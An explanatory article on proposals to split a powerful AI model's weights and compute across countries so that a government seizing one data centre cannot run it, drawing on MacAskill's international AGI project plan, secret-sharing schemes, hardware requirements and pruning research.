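# Splitting an AI model's weights and compute across countries so that no single site can run it

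## What is split, and what a seizure would yield

Splitting an AI model across borders is a proposed way for several countries to share control of one powerful system. The partners divide the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the machines that run it, or both among data centres in different countries, so that a government that seizes the data centre on its own soil does not get a working system. The idea draws on cryptography, international politics and the engineering of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers have worked on parts of it since at least 2018, and a plan for an international AI project published in 2026 included a version of it.

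A site is one data centre under the physical control of one country. A seizure happens when the host state or another party takes physical control of a site in violation of the agreement. Sending soldiers to the site would count, and so would quietly telling the operator to lock out the foreign engineers.

### How a language model runs

A language model consists mainly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with all the weights and suitable chips can run the model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. That size is realistic, since the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer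 Anthropic.

The assumed model has 60 layers of weights and generates text one token (roughly a short word) at a time. The software first turns each token of the user's prompt into a list of 8,192 numbers, a length known as the model's width. The first layer multiplies this list by its weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and outputs a new list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. Each later layer does the same with the activations from the layer before it. A final multiplication turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the layers.

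The model uses only 50 billion of its trillion weights to process any one token. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them. The choice changes from token to token, so the operator has to keep all trillion weights loaded.

All of this is multiplication, which needs the actual numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the computation requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Methods exist for calculating on encrypted numbers, but they judged that homomorphic encryption, the best-known family, was still far too slow for models of this size.

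### Why a divided key protects only stored weights

Encryption protects a stored file well. A project can encrypt the terabyte of weights, store the encrypted file anywhere, and guard only the key. It can also divide the key among partners. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a curve crosses an axis, and each partner receives a different point on that curve. With a threshold of six, any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five points are consistent with every possible key.

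Suppose nine countries hold such points, and six of them agree to run the model in one data centre. They send in their points, and the machines there rebuild the key, decrypt the file and load a trillion readable weights into the chips' memory. The weights stay there for as long as the model serves users, perhaps for months, with no further vote. If the host government seizes the building in the third week, the points held in other countries offer no protection, because the weights are already decrypted.

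Chip makers offer a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design in which a small loader program runs in such an environment. A key server releases the decryption key only after the machine proves, with a cryptographic signature, that it is running approved code. The loader then decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying. NVIDIA, the largest maker of those chips, publishes a reference design that follows much the same sequence on a customer's own premises.

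These designs address a different threat from seizure. Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers for security at the physical data centre, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. That is sensible for a company worried about hackers, but in a seizure the supplier would answer to the government seizing the site. The hardware might protect the weights by itself, but there is little evidence that it would. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey, notes that earlier independent tests of trusted environments on ordinary processors found numerous potential vulnerabilities, that the versions on AI chips had seen little independent testing, and that most could not yet cover many accelerators working together. A model of a trillion weights needs many accelerators, so most of those versions could not have covered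 it.

Even if the weights can't be extracted from the chips, a state that controls the building and can send requests to the running machines can use the model without copying it. Anthropic has raised the possibility of independent key servers managed by outside parties. With these, partner countries could refuse to provide the key at the next restart, but they would have no control between restarts.

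### Three arrangements

People who speak of a model "split across countries" may have any of three quite different arrangements in mind.

When a model is split in storage but joined in use, countries hold parts of a key, or of the encrypted file, and combine them inside one data centre whenever they want to run the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. Advocates of model locking present it as a way to delay or gate deployment and do not claim it is a full safeguard.

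Under a split, no site has all the weights. In this example, the assumed model runs at three sites, in the eastern United States, western Europe and Japan. The American site runs layers 1 to 20 and sends the activations to Europe. The European site runs layers 21 to 40 and sends its activations to Japan. The Japanese site finishes the calculation and returns the chosen token so that work on the next one can begin. Each site's part of the weights, called a shard, is about 333 gigabytes (calculated from the assumed values). Every token needs all three sites, so any partner can withdraw its consent at any time by no longer replying. The split adds network traffic and delay to every token.

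The last arrangement spreads the compute over several countries but puts a complete copy of the weights at each site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an option of this kind, in which a US-led partnership of allies would train a model and could then transfer it to a licensed entity in each participating state, which would sell access to users there. No member would depend on a foreign data centre for its service, which is attractive to smaller countries. However, each additional site is one more place where somebody could seize the whole model.

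### The Forethought proposal

The most concrete plan to combine these elements comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built and ran communications satellites. He suggests nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which advanced chip production depends on.

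Voting shares would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders a combined 15%, with the rest going to later members and non-members in good standing. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

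The physical arrangements are meant to help enforce that second rule. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founder, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. MacAskill says the kill switches and the split weights guard against American defection, for example the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

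The plan splits the weights in storage and joins them in use. Its wording about distributing parts could also describe a split in use, but a footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. (The footnote is easiest to find in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, and in the Effective Altruism Forum copy.) Once six founders have agreed to deploy, nothing in the plan prevents the complete model from running at any of the project's sites. Daily operation would then look like split compute with full weights at each site, with half of the compute on American soil.

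This fits badly with the danger MacAskill names. When the project has just created AGI, the weights are readable in the memory of the machines that trained them, and the founders' key parts protect only the copies on disk. Protecting the weights in memory therefore depends on the kill switches. If they cut the power or wipe the memory in time, only an encrypted file remains at the site, and the six-of-nine rule prevents the host from restarting the model alone. But the switches must work inside a building that the host controls, and MacAskill does not describe a mechanism. If a switch waits for a stop signal, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable first. A switch that shuts the machines down whenever a regular permission signal fails to arrive would be harder to defeat, though the host's engineers would still have physical access to the hardware.

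He doubts that Washington would accept the switches. Another footnote, crediting Lukas Finnveden, offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy its own whenever it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. This would reduce the value of what a seizure would yield, but the weights would survive on the defector's own chips. The draft treaty text in the appendix is weaker still, because it keeps the half-and-half division of compute but mentions neither kill switches nor encrypted weights.

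MacAskill calls the note a work in progress, expects many of its specifics to be wrong, and writes in a footnote that he has grown more hesitant about an international project since he first drafted it. The note is still unusually specific, so it matters that it leaves out the one arrangement in which no host ever has the whole model.

### Shared model governance before 2026

The literature on that arrangement is mostly about partners who distrust one another's judgement, and less about military seizure. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing a network between parties so that each must consent to every pass through it, and measured how much retraining it would take to replace a missing layer.

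*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, gave the idea a political purpose under the heading of shareable execution control. If several parties can control a single system, each has less reason to race to build its own. In the agenda's scenario, an institute called Alpha worries about the risks that another, Beta, might take, so it offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. In its simplest form, the system would require several users' passwords before it runs. Stakeholders may not want to trust cryptography alone and may prefer to separate the components physically and share them out, an option for which the agenda cites the 2018 work. It also gives two warnings that apply directly to MacAskill's switches. The system is not worth sharing if partners shut down their components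 too often, and the power to threaten to shut down something a society depends on invites abuse.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes commercial and regulatory motives for joint control. Firms that pool data, computing power or researchers may want a guarantee that they will share the profits, or a company may give an outside body a say to prove that it complies with a law. The paper also describes the copy problem, which applies to model weights. Whoever receives a piece of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical limit stops them from passing it on. The paper compares joint control to a safety-deposit box with several keys, which also shows the limit of dividing a key, because once the partners have opened the box together, any one of them can take the contents.

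By 2024 the idea had a settled name, shared model governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines it as distributing control over training or inference (running a trained model) so that either can go ahead only if all parties agree, and mentions collaboration between state-backed institutes as a use. The paper lists three technical routes. Model splitting keeps the weights split while the model runs. Cryptographic computation does too, and also hides the weights from the sites that compute on them, but it is around a hundred times slower in the systems the paper cites. Trusted execution environments come closest to splitting the weights in storage and joining them for use, because the parties agree on the program and the chip then works on readable weights in a protected area. The paper found little earlier work on splitting models for shared governance and described governance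 through trusted execution environments as hypothetical.

### What the seizing party gets

Suppose the host government of one site in the running example breaks the agreement. Under the divided-key arrangement, it holds one of nine key parts, and six are needed to use the key. What it has on the first day depends on the arrangement and, for the divided key, on whether the machines are powered on. The figures are calculated from the assumed values.

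| Arrangement | What the site contains | What the seizing party lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Split in storage, joined in use; machines off | One terabyte of encrypted weights | Five more key parts |
| Split in storage, joined in use; model running | All one trillion weights, readable inside the chips | Nothing it needs to keep the model running; a way past the chips' protections if it wants a copy |
| Split in use, three sites | 20 of 60 layers, about 333 gigabytes | The other 40 layers, about 667 gigabytes, and its partners' cooperation |
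| Split compute, full weights at every site | The complete model | The other sites' machines |

A state that seizes a site running the whole model gets the weights along with machines already connected and running them, whereas a thief who copies the weights still has to find somewhere to run them. The Chinese developer Moonshot has published the weights of its model Kimi K3, for which it recommends configurations of 64 or more accelerators. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that a country that wants its own fallback needs the weights, but that having them is not enough.

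Under a split in use, whoever seizes the western European site holds the racks, the shard, the network equipment and perhaps some of the staff. They also know how the model is built, including its number of layers, its width and its routing rules, because running the middle twenty layers requires knowing most of that. They have any recordings the operators kept of the activations that came in from America and went out to Japan. They do not have the users' text in plain form, since prompts enter at the American site and the Japanese site picks each new token.

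The running service stops as soon as the other two sites stop responding. The seizing party can then try to train replacements for the forty missing layers, starting from the twenty it has. Martic and colleagues assumed an adversary with everything except the missing weights, including the full training data. A government that seizes one site may have less than that, unless a domestic AI company can supply data and engineers. It may also be short of chips, because a site that ran only a third of the model may have only enough chips for that third.

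## How much hardware one running copy needs

One copy of the assumed model runs on about eight current accelerators, and a data centre that serves a whole country has thousands. A seized site with all the weights could therefore run the model even with a small share of the project's total compute, unless the whole service were very small. Dividing the machines among countries only limits how many copies the site can run and how quickly it can train the model further.

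### Memory for one copy

An accelerator works quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory, so the accelerators running the assumed model need enough combined memory to hold all 1,000 gigabytes of its weights. NVIDIA's H200, an older chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. A server with eight of the newer B300 chips has about 2,100 gigabytes.

The chips also need memory for each conversation's KV cache, which holds intermediate results from all the earlier tokens so that the chips don't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. In the coding and office sessions that NVIDIA (2026) analysed, the median text was about 30,000 tokens long at the model's first response and about 200,000 by its three-hundredth. Once the assumed model was loaded, eight H200s would have 128 gigabytes left for all users'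 caches and the software, which is very tight. Eight B300s would have about 1,100 gigabytes left. One copy therefore needs one server of current chips (B300s) or two servers of older ones (H200s) (arithmetic on assumed values).

The published requirements of a real model are consistent with this. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has 1.05 trillion weights and uses about 52 billion of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it uses only four of its 128 experts (the alternative blocks described earlier) at each step, plus one shared expert.

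Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), a guide from a technology blog, puts the download at 1.06 terabytes and lists the hardware that developers of serving software have confirmed can run the model. One server with eight B300s is enough, as is one with eight of AMD's MI350X chips. The weights would fit on eight H200s but would fill about 137 of each chip's 141 gigabytes, so the instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, spread the model over two H200 servers.

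Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 also runs on fairly modest hardware. According to the hosting company Featherless, it has 2.8 trillion weights, but it takes up only 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores most of them in four bits. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, but NVIDIA's recipes use 16 to 32. A user report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two H200 servers. In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack ran it for $64 an hour on 32 H100s, an older chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Moonshot's figure looks like advice for serving many users efficiently, and a seizing party could start with much less.

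To stop a site from running the assumed model by limiting only its compute, the partners would have to keep the site below about eight chips, which is too few for a useful data centre.

Cost would also not deter a government that has just seized a site, because it already has the machines and its former partners are unlikely to sell it access. Digital Matters estimates that the hardware for one copy of Mistral Large 4 rents for tens of thousands of dollars a month, and that an eight-chip server would have to produce about 17,000 tokens per second around the clock to be cheaper than buying access from Mistral. Most companies would therefore buy access instead.

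### Storing the weights in fewer bits

The threshold of eight chips is based on storing each weight in one byte, or eight bits. Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, four bits 16 and two bits four. To represent the weights more accurately with so few values, the software gives each small group of weights its own scaling factor, so that the stored value times the factor approximates the original weight.

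Mistral published a 4-bit version of Large 4. Within four weeks of the release, outside developers had made 2-bit and 1-bit versions without Mistral's help, and a seizing party's engineers could do the same. The names are slightly misleading because parts of the model stay at higher precision. In Mistral's 4-bit version, only the experts use four bits, and the other layers keep eight. The averages in the table are the published file sizes divided by 1.05 trillion weights.

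| Version of Mistral Large 4 | File size | Average bits per weight | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,060 GB | 8.1 | Eight B300s or sixteen H200s |
| 4-bit | 610 GB | 4.6 | Four B200s or B300s |
| 2-bit (smallest) | 298 GB | 2.3 | One desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | One desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |

Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, an article for the French site Mac4Ever, reports the four-chip figure as Mistral's own requirement. The desktop computer is an Apple machine with an M3 Ultra processor. *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts the download, confirmed that Large 4 runs on one at about 15 tokens per second. They must have used one of the heavily compressed versions, because the 4-bit file does not fit.

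Mistral reports that its compressed 4-bit version loses no accuracy on the tests it lists, but Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much accuracy the 1-bit and 2-bit versions lose. A party that seizes the weights can count on running the model on four good chips. It might also be able to run a 1-bit or 2-bit version on a desktop computer, but it would not know in advance how much worse that version would be.

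### From chips to copies and tokens

A "copy" can mean either a set of weights loaded across a group of chips or a single AI worker working on its own task. One loaded set of weights can serve many workers at once, because the chips process several conversations together. The number of loaded sets depends on memory, while the number and speed of workers depend mostly on how many tokens the chips can produce each second.

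MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures that rate on multi-step coding and office tasks. In the November 2026 results that NVIDIA reports, 48 of its GB300 chips (a B300 paired with NVIDIA's own processor) ran 48 sessions of Kimi K3 at once. Each session received an average of 56 tokens per second, and the system produced 2,210 per second in total, or 46 per chip. With the next generation, Rubin, 32 chips ran 1,024 sessions at about 50 tokens per second each and produced 41,414 per second in total, or 1,294 per chip. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin one.

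The table scales these rates to sites of two sizes. The first row is calculated from the assumed model, and the other rows use Kimi K3's measured rates.

| | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the assumed model in memory, eight chips each | 125 | 12,500 |
| Simultaneous sessions, GB300 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per second, GB300 | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| Simultaneous sessions, Rubin | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
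| Tokens per second, Rubin | 1.3 million | 129 million |

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, about twice as many as the assumed model, so the assumed model would probably run faster on the same chips. A site could also serve more sessions by running each one more slowly. The gap between the two generations depends heavily on the test. In the MLPerf results, Rubin produces a little over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, claims a gap of up to thirty times per megawatt between the same generations, based on NVIDIA's own measurements.

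Even so, the comparison shows that dividing the compute gives little protection. If three sites have equal compute, whoever seizes one gets a third of the project's output. In the MLPerf results, one generation of chips changes the output per chip by a factor of 28. A host with a third of the machines could therefore produce more tokens than the other two sites together if its machines were newer than theirs.

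### Computation for further training

A seized model is more useful if the new owner can keep improving it, and a shortage of chips matters most for training. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. A site with 1,000 similar chips would need nearly four times as long to repeat the run, even if it had the data and the engineers. A site with 100,000 would have 26 times as many chips as Mistral used.

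Improving a finished model takes less. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and then spent three weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Lautier, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks done by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. If that work occupied all 3,800 chips, 1,000 chips would take about eleven weeks. With 100,000 chips it would take less than a day if speed rose in proportion, though in practice it would rise by less. Chips used for this work could not serve users at the same time.

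A cap on compute would therefore slow a small site considerably but a large one hardly at all. If the model were split across sites, the seized chips would also be needed to train replacements for the missing layers, a much larger job than improving a complete model.

### Whether a few copies would be enough

How much hardware is needed by whoever seizes a site depends on what they want the model for. Suppose a government wants to replace the service its population has lost. A site with 1,000 GB300s produces about four billion tokens a day at the measured rate. For a population of 50 million, that is 80 tokens each, roughly a short paragraph. With 100,000 chips, each person would get 8,000 tokens a day, enough for a useful public service. For this purpose, dividing the compute makes seizing a site less valuable.

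Other uses need much less hardware. A government might want the model to look for security flaws in another country's software, and it has to find a flaw only once to use it many times. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier, news.at reports. A thousand sessions would be a large team for such work, each writing about 50 tokens per second, day and night, while a fast typist writes about one word per second. Much of the output would be wrong or useless, as with any model, but a government could tolerate that. The same is true of analysing intercepted messages or designing a weapon, if the model is good enough at these tasks. The first few copies provide most of the benefit in these uses, so limiting the number of copies does little to reduce it.

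The hardest case is the one that worries MacAskill, in which a founder takes control just after the project creates AGI. If the advantage comes mainly from the amount of work the system can do, such as by running millions of automated researchers, the size of the seized site matters a great deal. The remaining partners would still have the same model and the rest of the machines, so they could keep up or stay ahead. If the advantage comes from doing something that nobody could do before, a handful of copies may be enough. Nobody knows which would be true of AGI, so an arrangement meant to guard against seizure shouldn't depend on the answer.

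### The case for dividing only the compute

Besides offering the independence that attracts smaller countries, a full copy at every site lets each site answer its own users without waiting for activations from abroad. If one host defects, the others lose its machines but keep a working model. Partners who mainly fear being cut off would choose this arrangement over splitting the model during use, though it does very little for those who mainly fear that one partner will run the model alone.

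The limit on compute also works only if the party that seizes a site has no other suitable chips, because a host with the complete weights can load them onto any it controls. The United States has by far the most. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre alone has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's compute outside the United States, but an American government with the readable weights could replace that half by requisitioning commercial data centres at home. Dividing the compute would restrain small founding members such as the Netherlands or New Zealand, which have no such reserve, but it would do the least against an American defection, which the plan's safeguards are mainly meant to prevent.

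## Where to cut the model and how many sites must cooperate

Dividing the machines does so little against the strongest partner that partners who fear a defection have to divide the weights and keep them divided while the model runs. They must decide where to cut the model and whether running it requires all the sites or only some. These choices determine how much of a working model a party has on the first day after a seizure.

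### Blocks of consecutive layers

The three-site example in the opening section cuts the model between layers. Engineers call each block of consecutive layers that runs in one place a pipeline stage. Some networks already cut models this way to save on hardware. *Model Agnostic Hybrid Sharding for Heterogeneous Distributed Inference* (Angione, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company Nesa, describes a chain of machines that each run one block, so that people without expensive chips can use large models.

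A single block cannot produce any text. The American site lacks the final multiplication that turns activations into a token, and the other two sites cannot compute the activations their layers take as input. This cut also needs the least traffic, because activations cross a border only at the end of a block.

### Slices through every layer

Partners can also split each layer across sites. Much of a layer's work is summing the contributions of small units called neurons, each of which uses the layer's input to calculate what it adds to the layer's 8,192 output numbers. If three sites each hold a third of the neurons in every layer, each site can sum its own neurons' contributions, but the sites must combine these partial sums before starting the next layer. That takes at least one exchange per layer, or 60 per token, so a model split this way would run far more slowly across oceans than one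 cut between layers.

A seized slice contains a third of the neurons in each of the 60 layers. The party holding it can feed in a prompt, skip the missing contributions and get tokens out, though probably poor ones. Martic and colleagues expected a model with some weights missing from every layer to be easy to restore. They based this on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that the network learns to work without any particular one. They also pointed to evidence that a small subnetwork, spread over all the layers, accounts for most of a model's performance. A party that happened to hold that subnetwork would have almost nothing to rebuild. But their experiments removed only whole layers, so they did not test this.

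Research on pruning, which means shrinking a model by deleting weights, has since supplied some evidence. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tested six models on 13 tasks after deleting half of the neurons inside their experts. Four kept between 83% and 88% of their performance, and the other two kept 61% and 66%. That fits the 2018 expectation, since half a model worked fairly well with no retraining. A seized slice would do worse, because the researchers used the whole model to rank the neurons by importance and kept the best half. The seizing party in the three-site example would have only a third, and its partners would have decided which third.

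### Separate experts

The third possible cut divides the experts of a mixture-of-experts model among sites. In such a model, a router picks a few experts per layer for each token. The experts contain nearly all the weights, for example 116 billion of the 122 billion in the open model Qwen3.5-122B (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*). In the assumed model, the weights outside the experts run for every token, so they are among the 50 billion active weights, and the experts hold at least 950 billion (arithmetic on assumed values). Partners could therefore give each site a copy of the small set of weights outside the experts and a third of the experts in each layer.

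Operators already spread experts over many chips inside one data centre. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Huawei keeps such a system running when a chip fails. The software removes the lost experts from the router's list, so the router sends each token to the best remaining ones. The paper reports that DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, could lose one expert in 32 with a minimal effect on accuracy.

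A model can also keep working after larger losses if the experts to lose are chosen well. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the experts in every layer of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with about one trillion weights, without retraining it afterwards. Their method, REAP, measures how strongly each expert contributes to its layer's output when the router picks it, and deletes the weakest. They compared it with a simpler rule that keeps the experts the router picks most often. The table shows scores in percent.

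| Kimi K2 | All experts | Half, chosen by REAP | Half, chosen by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63 | 62 | 6 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Using tools over several turns | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78 | 64 | 44 |

Half of the model could still write code, though it lost more than half of its score on longer exchanges with tools. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) also found that about half of the experts could be removed before scores fell below the full model's, and that scores fell more steeply after that. The frequency column matters more for a seizure. A half made up of the busiest experts looked sensible but could barely write code.

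A seizing party can't choose which experts it gets, so the closest experiments are those that deleted experts at random. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests this on two models that fit on a desktop machine. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests it on two others. The scores below are percentages of problems solved. For Jha's models, the random column is the average of three draws.

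| Model and test | All experts | Half, well chosen | Half, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, coding (Jha) | 89 | 90 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-26B, coding (Jha) | 93 | 89 | 14 |
| Qwen3-30B, general questions (Wang and colleagues) | 77 | 57 | 48 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 80 | 61 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general questions (Wang and colleagues) | 59 | 38 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 29 | 15 | 2 |

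Most of the general questions offer four answers, so 28% is little better than guessing. With a random three quarters of its experts remaining, Qwen3-30B did much better, scoring 69% on general questions and 49% on mathematics.

Tseng and colleagues attribute the steep fall to experts that regularly work together. In the models they studied, the router picks eight experts per layer, and deleting one also spoils the contribution of its partners. At 40% to 50% deletion, many such pairs break at once. If half the experts are missing at random, all eight of the router's choices are present in only about one case in 256 (calculated by treating the choices as independent), so substitutes do part of the work in almost every layer.

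A few experts matter far more than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts are "super experts", which produce extremely large outputs that later layers depend on. Deleting those ten cut the model's average score on hard reasoning tests from 75.6 to 1.8, while deleting ten others at random left it at 75.5. In the smaller models whose super experts they list, all of them are in the first few layers, so if the model were cut between layers, the site that runs the start of the model would hold them all.

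With an expert cut, partners could make each shard less useful by separating experts that work together and making sure that no site has all the super experts. A careless division could leave one site with the coding half of the model. The methods in the pruning papers are all meant to keep a model working, so the papers don't test how well a deliberately harmful division would hold up. Partners would also have to test their own model, because Jha found that the ranking method that worked best on Qwen did significantly worse than another on Gemma.

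Cutting between layers is the safer default because it leaves a single site with nothing that runs. A site that holds a slice or a set of experts may have a weakened model that runs immediately. How weak that model is depends on the share each site holds, which depends on how many sites must cooperate.

### Requiring every site

The simplest rule requires all sites to cooperate. Each of the n sites holds 1/n of the weights, with no overlap. In the three-site example, any two sites together still lack 333 gigabytes. With nine sites, each would hold 111 gigabytes, so eight colluding sites would still lack 111 gigabytes (calculated from assumed values).

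Every site then has a veto, and a failure at any site stops the service. That conflicts with a plan like MacAskill's, in which six of nine founders can approve a deployment against the wishes of the other three. To enforce his rule through the split, the partners need to distribute the weights so that any six sites together hold all of them but no five do.

### Requiring k of n sites

Storing some parts of the model at more than one site lets it run without every site. For example, to let any two of three sites run the model, the partners can cut it into three parts and store each part at a different pair of sites. Layers 1 to 20 go to Europe and Japan, layers 21 to 40 to America and Japan, and layers 41 to 60 to America and Europe. Any two sites then have all 60 layers between them, so if a government seizes one site, the other two can carry on. But each site now holds two thirds of the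 model, 667 gigabytes, instead of one third.

The same method works for any k-of-n rule, under which any k of the n sites can run the model and fewer than k cannot. C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m sites out of n.

1. List every possible group of k−1 sites. These are the largest groups that must not be able to run the model, and there are C(n, k−1) of them.
2. Cut the model into C(n, k−1) equal parts and label each part with one of the groups.
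3. Give each part to every site outside the group on its label.

Any k sites together hold all the weights, because each part's label lists only k−1 sites, so at least one of the k is not listed and holds that part. A coalition (sites that pool their shards) of exactly k−1 members lacks only the part labelled with its own group, since any other label leaves out at least one member. That part is 1/C(n, k−1) of the weights.

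Each part of the model goes to the n−(k−1) sites outside its group, so the sites together store n−k+1 complete copies. If these copies are divided equally among the n sites, each site stores (n−k+1)/n of the weights, or 1−(k−1)/n. When all sites must cooperate, k equals n and each site stores 1/n of the weights.

The table works out the cases for the assumed model of 1,000 gigabytes.

| Rule | Parts | Parts at each site | Weights at each site | Missing when one site short |
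|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 33% (333 GB) | 33% (333 GB) |
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 2 | 67% (667 GB) | 33% (333 GB) |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 6 | 60% (600 GB) | 10% (100 GB) |
| 6-of-9 | 126 | 56 | 44% (444 GB) | 0.8% (8 GB) |

Under 6-of-9, the share of the weights a coalition lacks shrinks quickly as it grows. One site lacks 56%, two lack 28%, three lack 12%, four lack 4%, and five lack one part in 126. With nine sites, a coalition one short of the threshold lacks the same share under 5-of-9, and a larger share under every other threshold.

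A cleverer layout of the raw weights would not help. If any k sites together must hold the whole model, at most k−1 sites can lack any given weight, so at most one group of k−1 sites can lack it. The shares missing from all such groups therefore add up to at most one whole model, and in a 6-of-9 arrangement the average group of five can lack at most 1/126 of the weights. The most the partners can do is divide this total unequally. For instance, they could leave the coalition they fear most without 10% of the weights, and the gaps of the other 125 groups would then add up to at most 90%. One obvious candidate for that coalition among MacAskill's founders is the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence.

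### Why the method suits secret shares

This kind of assignment comes from cryptography. Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki published it in 1987, in *Secret Sharing Scheme Realizing General Access Structure*, as a way to divide a secret under any rule about who may recover it, including k-of-n. The version described here is now called replicated secret sharing.

The difference is in what the parts contain. Suppose the secret is the digit 7 and any two of three sites may recover it. The dealer, who knows the secret, picks two random digits, say 4 and 8, then chooses a third, 5, so that the sum ends in 7. The dealer gives each digit to two of the three sites, as with the blocks of layers above. A site with the 4 and the 8 lacks the third digit, which could be anything from 0 to 9. From what the site knows, the secret is equally likely to be any digit, so the site has learned nothing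 about it.

Likewise, five sites with 125 of the 126 random-looking numbers have no more information about the secret than someone with none of them, so it does no harm that they are missing only one.

Raw weights have no such protection, because each part is readable and useful without the others. Under 6-of-9, five sites working together hold more than 99% of the model's weights. They can run the model without the missing weights, and they can also train replacements, starting from the weights they have. The split's security depends on the cost of that training, which is not necessarily low just because few weights are missing. Martic and colleagues found, in much smaller networks, that the number of missing weights mattered less than which weights they were.

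Still, five sites might not need to train anything. The assumed model has 60 layers, so each of the 126 equal parts is about half a layer, and the partners have to cut inside layers, by slices or by experts. A model cut in either way can still run with a part missing, though less well. If each part held one expert in 126 from every layer, five sites would lack about a quarter of the share of experts that DeepSeek V3 lost in Huawei's test, where the effect on accuracy was minimal.

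Holding back super experts would not close this gap. Each weight is missing from exactly one group of five, so ten super experts could protect the model against at most ten of the 126 groups. It is also unclear whether losing just one would cripple a model, since Su and colleagues measured the collapse after removing all of them together.

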